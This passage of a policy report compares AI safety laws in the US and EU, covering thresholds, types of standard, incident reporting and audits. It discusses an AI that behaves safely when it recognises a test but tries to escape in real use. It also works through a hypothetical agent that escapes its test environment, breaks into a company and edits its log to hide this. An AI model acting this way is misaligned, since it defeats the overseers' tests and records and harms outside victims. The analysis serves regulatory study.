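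All the deaths or damage must also come from "a single incident", a term the bill doesn't define. Suppose criminals use one model to break into 400 companies and cause $5 million in damage at each. The total is $2 billion, but if the attacks are separate incidents, none comes close to the threshold. A computer worm that spread by itself to the same 400 companies and caused the same damage would probably count as one incident.

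A gradual loss of control might not involve an incident. Businesses and governments could hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people could no longer take them back. Congress could add the words "or a series of related incidents", perhaps limited to incidents that involve the same model within 12 months. That would cover the 400 break-ins, but probably not the gradual loss of control.

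EU law is broader here. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. This description sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could include harm that builds up gradually. It is also much vaguer, so developers may find it harder to tell which harms they have to assess.

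The FRONTIER Act also requires the harm to come about through help with a weapon, certain conduct without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of control. Some accidents fit none of these. If an AI system running a chemical plant misread a sensor and caused an explosion that killed 60 people, it would not have helped with a weapon or evaded control. The clause on unsupervised conduct covers only cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, and a person who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of any of these.

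A cyberattack might also fall outside the clause on unsupervised conduct if a criminal approved each step, since that could count as meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act might still cover the attack as help with a "cyber weapon", another term it leaves undefined. The unofficial text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyber weapons, so the law would probably not cover an attack that a person closely supervised.

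The bill then excludes three kinds of risk. One is the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a model explains how a pathogen spreads, its developer can cite a textbook that does the same, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines 50 published facts into a workable plan that isn't itself public.

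The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include much military use. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. An AI agent nearly always works through other software, so developers and regulators would often have to argue about how much the model contributed.

### Three developers and three laws

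Three hypothetical developers show which firms the thresholds miss. Alder earns $3 billion a year and has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Birch has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and over the past three years it spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $40 million. Cedar has trained a model using 10²⁷ operations, and over the same three years it spent $50 billion and earned $60 billion. All three are independent companies that offer their models in the EU and California.

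| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Birch | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, but not as a large developer | Covered, but not as a large developer |
| Cedar | Presumed systemic risk | Large developer | Very large developer |

Neither American measure covers Alder, even though it could easily afford to comply, because it has no frontier model and its revenue alone doesn't matter. This may be reasonable if Alder's model is much less capable than Birch's. However, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would also stop California from lowering its own threshold to cover Alder, because the bill's restriction on state laws protects everyone who builds an AI model, including developers that have no duties under the bill. Under the November outline, California could probably still lower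 its threshold.

Birch has a more powerful model but would avoid the heaviest duties. Both American measures would require it to publish some information about its model and report serious incidents, but neither would require a safety framework. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes this division of duties for California. The FRONTIER Act would also require Birch's public report to include any risk assessments carried out under its framework. Birch could leave that part empty because it doesn't need a framework.

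Birch has spent twice the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer, but its revenue is just over $10 million below the revenue threshold. It could stay below that threshold by using its model internally and selling little. Customers would then have fewer chances to misuse the model, but a model can escape from its developer even if it has no customers.

The revenue test presumably protects start-ups, but a start-up that has spent $2 billion can afford an audit. Even a $5 million audit would be only 0.25% of that spending. Congress could cover Birch by dropping the revenue test for any frontier developer that has spent at least $1 billion.

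### How thresholds age

Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve, because developers can achieve the same capability with less compute. If the compute required halved every year, a new developer could match Birch's model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations after one year and 7.5 × 10²⁵ after two, which is below the American threshold. The requirement would take almost five years to fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a training threshold does not count.

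Cheaper chips and larger budgets also bring more models above the threshold. According to Mondaq, a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be well behind the best models of their time. A fixed threshold could therefore cover models that add little risk while missing efficient ones that add a lot.

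The FRONTIER Act would let officials correct only one of these errors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but could not lower them below the figures in the bill. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If tests in 2028 showed that models of Alder's size had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

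The restriction makes more sense for thresholds in dollars. At 3% inflation, $50 million in ten years would be worth about $37 million in today's money. The revenue test would therefore gradually cover smaller firms unless officials raised the threshold. But they could never lower it to cover a developer like Birch.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the provision does not limit it to increases. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but it cannot change them itself. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, which might require another law.

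A law can also avoid a fixed number. A recent executive order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold. The director can respond quickly, but developers may not know in advance whether the scheme will apply to them.

Congress may be reluctant to let an official lower a threshold, since one decision could impose new duties on dozens of companies. It could instead allow a reduction only after tests show that models below the threshold have a specified dangerous capability. The FRONTIER Act delays any change to its thresholds by at least 180 days, which would give newly covered developers some time to prepare.

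## Choosing what kind of standard to set

After deciding which developers a rule covers, a legislator has to decide what to require of them. A prescriptive rule specifies the precaution developers must take, a performance standard specifies the result they must achieve, and a management-based rule requires each developer to write and follow its own plan. If the legislator chooses poorly, a developer can comply with the law without reducing the risk.

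### When each kind of rule works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into making plans, acting on them and producing a result. A government can intervene at any of these stages. The best stage depends mainly on how cheaply the regulator can measure the result, and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

Prescriptive rules suit industries where firms work in similar ways and the technology rarely changes. The regulator can then research a good precaution once and require it everywhere. If firms differ, the same rule makes some take precautions they don't need and leaves others with too little protection. It also gives firms no reason to look for better precautions.

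Performance standards need a result that the regulator can measure, either directly or through a close substitute. For example, a government can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector in the chimney. The firm can then meet an emissions limit in the cheapest way it can find.

Management-based rules are most useful when firms vary and results are hard to measure. No laboratory test can show whether a chemical plant is safe, and OSHA's rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to wastewater works. The rule therefore requires each site to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit itself every three years.

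Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that a guardrail suits a road that is already mapped, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to map in advance. They prefer a "leash", a management-based rule that leaves room for new uses while people in the firm keep watch. They would still allow a few fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks about self-harm.

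Their examples include self-driving cars, social media and software that sorts job applications, which have little in common. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and train broadly similar models, so the case for management-based rules rests more on how fast those models change than on differences between firms. Regulators can also afford to supervise so few firms more closely. Coglianese and Lazer note that approving plans in advance becomes too expensive when a regulator has thousands of sites to cover, but a regulator with a dozen developers to cover would not have that problem.

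### Why a law may have to require both planning and action

A firm will sometimes plan for safety even when no rule requires it. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save the firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay up to that amount for it.

Now suppose a law makes the firm carry out whatever improvements it finds, and the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $2 million to fix. The expected value of the study falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing it. Coglianese and Lazer use these figures to show that requiring firms to act on their plans can backfire unless the law also requires them to plan.

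If a firm's interests are close to the public's, requiring it to plan may be enough. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. About 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because these saved money. Coglianese and Lazer think most problems call for requiring firms both to plan and to follow the plan, because firms would otherwise neither look hard enough for improvements nor pay for the ones they found.

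Theft of model weights falls somewhere between these cases. A developer that spent $500 million training a model has a strong reason to protect it from theft, but it will weigh the cost of security against its own loss, which may be much smaller than the damage the thieves could do. The gap is even wider for a catastrophic loss of control, because a developer can lose no more than it is worth.

### How well management-based rules have performed

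Some of the best-known evidence comes from food safety. Since the late 1990s, US meat and poultry plants have had to identify each point in their process where they could stop contamination, set a limit there, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records showing that they met it. Coglianese and Lazer report that salmonella became about 10 to 60% less common in meat after the change, depending on the product.

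Compliance was poor, though. Government reviewers examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, usually because the plant had not finished analysing its hazards. Even a flawed plan may help, but the US Department of Agriculture also introduced limits on salmonella in the same reform, so a performance standard may explain some of the improvement.

The evidence from chemical plants is weaker. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted its rule only in 1992 and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996. Something else must have caused any decline before 1992.

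Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could make a better comparison because only 14 states required factories to plan for reducing toxic chemicals. In data on about 31,000 factories nationwide, those under a planning law cut their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

It is less clear how long such gains last. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash found in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* that some effects of an EPA programme continued after it ended. That programme was voluntary and focused on outcomes, so the analogy is loose. The largest benefits of planning might also come late, when a company next redesigns its products or processes. But Coglianese and Crum warn that compliance tends to slip unless a regulator keeps checking.

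Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that management-based strategies can help but are too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese's enthusiasm for them in AI is consistent with that conclusion, because an environmental regulator can often measure emissions instead, while an AI regulator has no equivalent measure for the worst risks. The evidence from food and chemicals therefore supports management-based rules for AI mostly as the best of several weak options.

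### One duty written three ways: theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The table gives three versions of a rule to prevent such theft, with rough judgments of how each would perform.

| | Prescriptive rule | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty | Encrypt stored weights and let no more than 1 megabyte a second leave the system that holds them | A hired team with $1 million and three months must fail to copy the weights | Decide which thieves to guard against, write a plan to stop them and follow it |
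| Cost | Moderate, and partly wasted where another defence would work better | At least $1 million a test, plus the defences needed to pass | Staff time, plus whatever defences the developer chooses |
| Enforcement | Easy: an inspector checks the settings | Fairly easy, if skilled and honest testers are available | Hard: an inspector has to judge the plan |
| Goes out of date | Within a year or two | When real thieves outgrow the test | Whenever the developer stops revising the plan |

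Under the prescriptive version, a thief would need about 11.6 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives the developer time to notice. If engineers learned to compress the model to a quarter of its size, the thief would need less than three days. The rule would be just as easy to enforce, but it would protect much less.

The performance standard would adapt better, because the developer could change its defences as long as it still passed. But passing would be limited evidence of security. If ten independent attempts all failed, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A foreign intelligence agency would also have far more money and time than the test's $1 million and three months.

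The FRONTIER Act uses the management-based version. Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer's framework must describe its cybersecurity against unauthorized modification or transfer of nonpublic weights. The clause itself doesn't specify which attackers the developer must stop, so one company might prepare for a spy agency and another only for an amateur hacker.

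For the theft of model weights, a regulator could sensibly combine all three kinds of standard: a plan for the whole system, regular tests by hired attackers, and a short list of fixed measures, such as encryption, that no careful developer would omit. The Department of Agriculture made a similar choice when it added limits on bacteria to its planning rule.

### The same exercise for loss of control

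A prescriptive rule to prevent loss of control might ban internet connections on the computers developers use to test agents. It would have applied directly to Anthropic's test in 2026, where a misunderstanding left the connection open. But it would stop developers from testing agents on work that needs the internet, and a system might still find a way out that the rule's author had not considered.

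A performance standard might require a chance of escape below 1 in 10,000 per task. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the developer would have to run simulated tasks and count the escapes. If it saw none in 30,000 independent runs, it could be 95% confident that the rate in those simulations was below the limit.

The result is valid only if the system behaves in simulations as it does in real use. Suppose it tries to escape in 1 of every 1,000 tasks that it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will try to escape in only 1 of every 20,000 simulated runs. It would easily meet the standard, even though its rate in real use would be ten times the limit. More runs wouldn't fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in simulations.

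Developers could make matters worse by training a system until it passed, since that might teach it to recognise tests instead of making it safer. Even an accurate escape rate would not measure the risk of catastrophe, because nobody knows what share of escapes would end in one.

Some narrower results are measurable. A regulator could require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a system on its own computers within ten minutes, and hold a drill to check. This requirement would be worth having, but a drill on a cooperative system doesn't show whether staff would notice an escape in time or could reach copies on other people's machines.

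That leaves a management-based rule as the main tool. The developer would have to work out how its system could escape, plan how to contain it, watch for warning signs and revise the plan after each incident. The regulator would still struggle to judge whether the plan was good enough. As Coglianese and Lazer point out, the conditions that rule out other standards can also make it hard to tell what counts as good management.

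### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, combined several kinds of duty for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (bill text quoted by Digital Trends). The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer directly controlled, so it would not have applied to copies that others had downloaded.

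The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. This is the language of negligence law, but the duty would have applied before anyone was hurt. A developer would have first judged which risks were reasonable, and a court could have overruled it if the state sued. The standard could therefore have risen as safety methods improved, but a developer might not have learned what it required until it lost a case.

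In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

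The point about small models is fair, but it justifies extending the bill rather than abandoning it. The objection about settings is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a system can escape before anyone has put it to use. The wish for rules that keep pace is a reason to choose a management-based approach, which was a large part of the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He describes the bill's main effect as making developers create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, and finds it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's statement that "Safety protocols must be adopted." This slightly understates the bill, because its duty of reasonable care would have let a court find a developer's protocol inadequate.

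SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the published plan and dropped both the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its risk thresholds, its safeguards and its use of national and international standards, and must review it at least once a year. But the developer sets the thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to be strict. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the models trained with the most computing power, so Newsom's objection about smaller models applies to it too.

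The penalties are also modest, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. Suppose a safeguard promised in a framework costs $20 million, and the state has a 50% chance of catching a developer that leaves it out. If a court treated the omission as one violation, the expected fine would be at most $500,000, so the fine alone would not make the developer keep its promise. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so the same omission could lead to fines of up to $100 million after 100 days, or an expected fine of up to $50 million.

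### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union asks developers for more reasoning than California does. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while the rest must show compliance another way. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

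The chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattack;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. For each risk it finds, it describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

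The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with tiers it set in advance. A tier for cyberattack might be the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The developer must also leave a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, it has to add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.

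This is still a management-based rule, because the developer defines the tiers. But the developer must explain its choices to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can challenge them when enforcing the AI Act, so a weak tier is easier to contest than under SB 53. The Code is less convincing on loss of control, where a measurable tier depends on the same tests that a system might recognise as tests.

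### The FRONTIER Act's benchmark

The FRONTIER Act would take some of the choice away from the largest developers by requiring a test that weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. An independent verification organization would propose the metrics for this test when applying for a licence. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could consult panels of experts, and could grant the licence only after finding every element of the proposal adequate.

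Congress would write the formula, a private body would turn it into tests, and an official would approve the tests. None of the three would have to publish a maximum probability of catastrophe. One private body might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and another 0.1%, and developers could choose the more lenient one unless the Under Secretary insisted on similar limits.

The benchmark also lets a popular model be more dangerous than an unpopular one. Suppose two models each have a 0.5% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If one brings $20 billion a year in benefits and the other brings $3 billion, only the first would pass, although both threaten the public equally. Congress could avoid this by also capping risk regardless of benefits, though the risk would be no easier to measure.

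Developers that are large but not very large would have to follow their own frameworks, much as in California, instead of meeting the benchmark. However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year, and so could tighten them without a new law.

| Measure | Who first decides what risk is acceptable? | Who can reject that decision? |
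|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | A court |
| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody, as long as the developer follows its framework |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A verification organization, using approved metrics | The Under Secretary, through the approval and licensing of the organization |

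### Technical standards and the EU's delay

Laws often leave the details to technical standards written by committees of experts, many of them from the industry concerned. The main international standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A standard can turn a vague duty such as "appropriate cybersecurity" into something an engineer can follow, and a committee can usually revise it more easily than a parliament can amend a statute.

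But a standard may itself be management-based. ISO 14001, the best-known standard for environmental management, requires a company to set its own goals and check its progress, but not to reach any particular level of performance. ISO's 2023 standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, takes a similar approach. A law that refers developers to such a standard may only require them to follow plans they wrote themselves. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to explain how they use recognised standards, but developers can't use a standard for containing a frontier model if nobody has written one.

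The EU relied more heavily on standards for the AI Act's high-risk uses. For these, the Act sets only general requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because the subject was new and their members had to reach consensus.

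Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that companies could not prepare properly without the standards. The resulting law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

Late standards were a central reason for the delay, but some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and many companies had lobbied for more time. Companies could have shown compliance without the standards, and the Commission had the power to write its own specifications if the standards were late. Still, few companies want to redesign a product and then learn that the official standard requires something else.

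The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The Code of Practice was also late, by about two months, but it was published before that date. A legislature that plans to rely on technical standards could therefore prepare a simpler interim code and state in the law that the duties begin on a fixed date, whether or not the standards are finished.

### How to recognise paper compliance

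Paper compliance means producing the documents that a management-based rule requires without making anything safer. It has happened in the food industry, and Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" unless outsiders check on them.

An incomplete list of hazards is a common sign of a weak safety plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain that a firm has little reason to list a hazard that is expensive to fix and that an inspector would never find on their own. A regulator might notice that an AI developer's framework has ten pages on users asking for weapon recipes but only one paragraph on the developer's own agents. The regulator could compare the listed hazards with the incidents that rival developers have reported and ask about any gaps.

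Records can also look better than the work behind them. US inspectors visited fish processors about once a year, and in about half of the visits the chosen production line was not running, so they could check only the paperwork. A developer's log that shows every safety test completed on time and no problems found may reflect excellent safety, easy tests or edited records. Employees often know which explanation is true, and SB 53 lets staff responsible for critical safety risks sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

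The best evidence is whether the framework ever changes a decision. A developer might raise a risk threshold shortly before a new model would cross it, or finish a safety assessment after announcing the release date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that materially changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. A regulator could also ask when the framework last delayed a release or led to a new safeguard. A developer might have no example because its models are safe, but if it has released several increasingly capable models without one, the regulator should look more closely at its thresholds.

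Spotting these signs takes expertise that a regulator may not have. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Two of the department's largest inspection offices expected to take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to review, but a frontier model could be obsolete long before such a slow review was finished.

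## Checking compliance through reports, audits and outside verification

A regulator cannot tell from a safety framework alone whether the developer follows it, or whether following it would prevent a catastrophe. It can learn more from the developer's reports, from employees and from outside experts.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | What the developer tested and what it found | Anything the developer redacted or never tested |
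| Confidential incident report | What went wrong, and sometimes why | Failures that nobody noticed or that fall outside the legal definition |
| Whistleblower | Problems that managers hid or ignored | Problems that employees did not recognise |
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer kept its promises | Whether the promises were worth making |
| Adequacy assessment | Whether the safeguards are good enough | Dangers that no available test can detect |

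### Reports and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Outsiders can compare these summaries with the developer's framework, though the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. The laws also require the developer to provide confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. The confidential summaries matter most for loss of control, which can happen before a model is released.

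Employees may know about dangers that never appear in a report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a falsified test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

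The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection, although the bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### One incident and three deadlines

Cedar is the largest of the invented developers used earlier to compare the laws. It offers its models in California, New York and the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find that an agent has left its test environment and broken into a logistics company's computers. They stop it within an hour. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $300,000. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, investigators discover that the agent had edited its activity log to hide what it was doing. The test was meant to measure programming skill, not deception.

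Under California law, the edited log matters more than the break-in. Loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. But a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's law has the same clause on deception (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Suppose Cedar concludes on Wednesday that the edit to the log meets these conditions.

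| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Thursday 18 March, 15 days after Wednesday's discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March, 72 hours after the discovery |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Saturday 6 March, 5 days after Cedar learned of the break-in |

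In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White highlight the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. They explain that the clock also starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so Cedar could not extend the deadline by waiting for certainty. If the agent had been altering a hospital's medicine orders and lives were at immediate risk, both states would require Cedar to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

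The EU deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Cedar would then have to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June.

The EU would also learn more from Cedar's report than New York would. According to IRMI, a New York report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The EU report would also have to include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action, which regulators could use to look for the same weakness at other developers.

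### Whether near misses count

Suppose Cedar's firewall had stopped its agent before it reached the logistics company. California and New York would probably require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer. The EU probably would not require one, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would count any "loss of control", even without an injury, but it doesn't define the term, so Cedar could argue that it never lost control because its firewall stopped the agent.

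These gaps matter because near misses may be the only evidence available before a catastrophe. Aviation has a better reporting system. US pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report promptly.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers incidents, states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The chapter also calls on developers to keep records before an incident occurs, because staff might otherwise lose or overwrite the evidence needed to explain it.

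### How the EU has used its information powers

The European Commission can also ask developers for information without waiting for an incident report. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

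Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the content they used for training. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not prove that a company broke the law.

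The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is probably that the Act's duties apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, while OpenAI's agent escaped during a test.

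The Commission can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are inadequate. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, which would make it less dependent on what developers choose to disclose.

### Following a plan and having a good plan

Suppose Cedar promises in its framework to ask each new model 20 questions about making biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model answers more than 15 correctly. A new model answers 14 correctly, so Cedar releases it. A compliance auditor would check whether Cedar had asked the questions, marked the answers honestly and applied its own limit, and would find that it had. Cedar could still fail an assessment of adequacy, in which the assessor would ask whether those were the right questions and why the limit was 15 instead of 5.

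Illinois requires only the audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the developer's mitigations are sufficient, although Mondaq describes the audits as examining a model's risks and mitigations.

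A compliance audit can still uncover skipped tests, altered records and safeguards that exist only on paper. But it can also favor developers that promise little. A developer that promises weekly security tests and completes 45 of 52 may have to explain the seven it missed, while one that promises a single yearly test and completes it has nothing to explain. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so a cautious lawyer might recommend promising only the yearly test.

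The FRONTIER Act would require similar audits of large developers, and very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization.

### How independent verification would work

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a verification organization would need approved metrics to get a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would keep its methods up to date. Once licensed, it would have to report its sources of funding and check its staff for conflicts of interest. Developers would have to hire a licensed organization within a year after the first one with spare capacity received its licence, so the duty would never begin if no organization qualified.

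Verification organizations would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The organization would have to report any serious restriction on its work. Illinois auditors also see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict even their note-taking.

The organization would report at least every six months. It would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get the wording softened before the government saw the report. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the organization would have another seven days to judge whether they were adequate. If new evidence overturned a favourable finding, the organization would have to issue a supplementary report within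 seven days.

If the organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would begin only when the organization reached that conclusion, so it could deliberate for three weeks and still meet the deadline. Congress could instead start the period once the organization reasonably believed there was such a risk, as New York does for incidents.

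The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's licence on any of these grounds:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- it lost its independence or failed in its other duties;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- a model it had verified did not meet the required level of risk mitigation.

In the last case, an organization could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer's failure to apply it was to blame. This defence encourages candour, but it may also lead organizations to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

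Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verification organization only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That protection might attract firms that a single large claim would bankrupt, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing the licence.

The consequences for the developer are less clear. It could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a report, but the July text lists no penalty for failing the assessment. A developer might be able to publish a poor assessment and carry on, unless regulations required corrective action or the danger was imminent.

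### What experts thought of mandatory audits

In January and February 2025, before any state had passed such a law, RAND researchers asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results. The researchers used the Delphi method, surveying the panel in three rounds so that members could reconsider their answers in light of the group's.

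The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and their doubts about feasibility grew as the survey went on. They gave the best ratings to voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

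A Delphi study records what experts think and does not test whether a measure works. The panel also had only 24 members. Even if RAND had chosen them at random and half had favoured a measure, support among all such experts could plausibly have been from about 30% to 70%. The panel met more than a year before the break-ins of July 2026.

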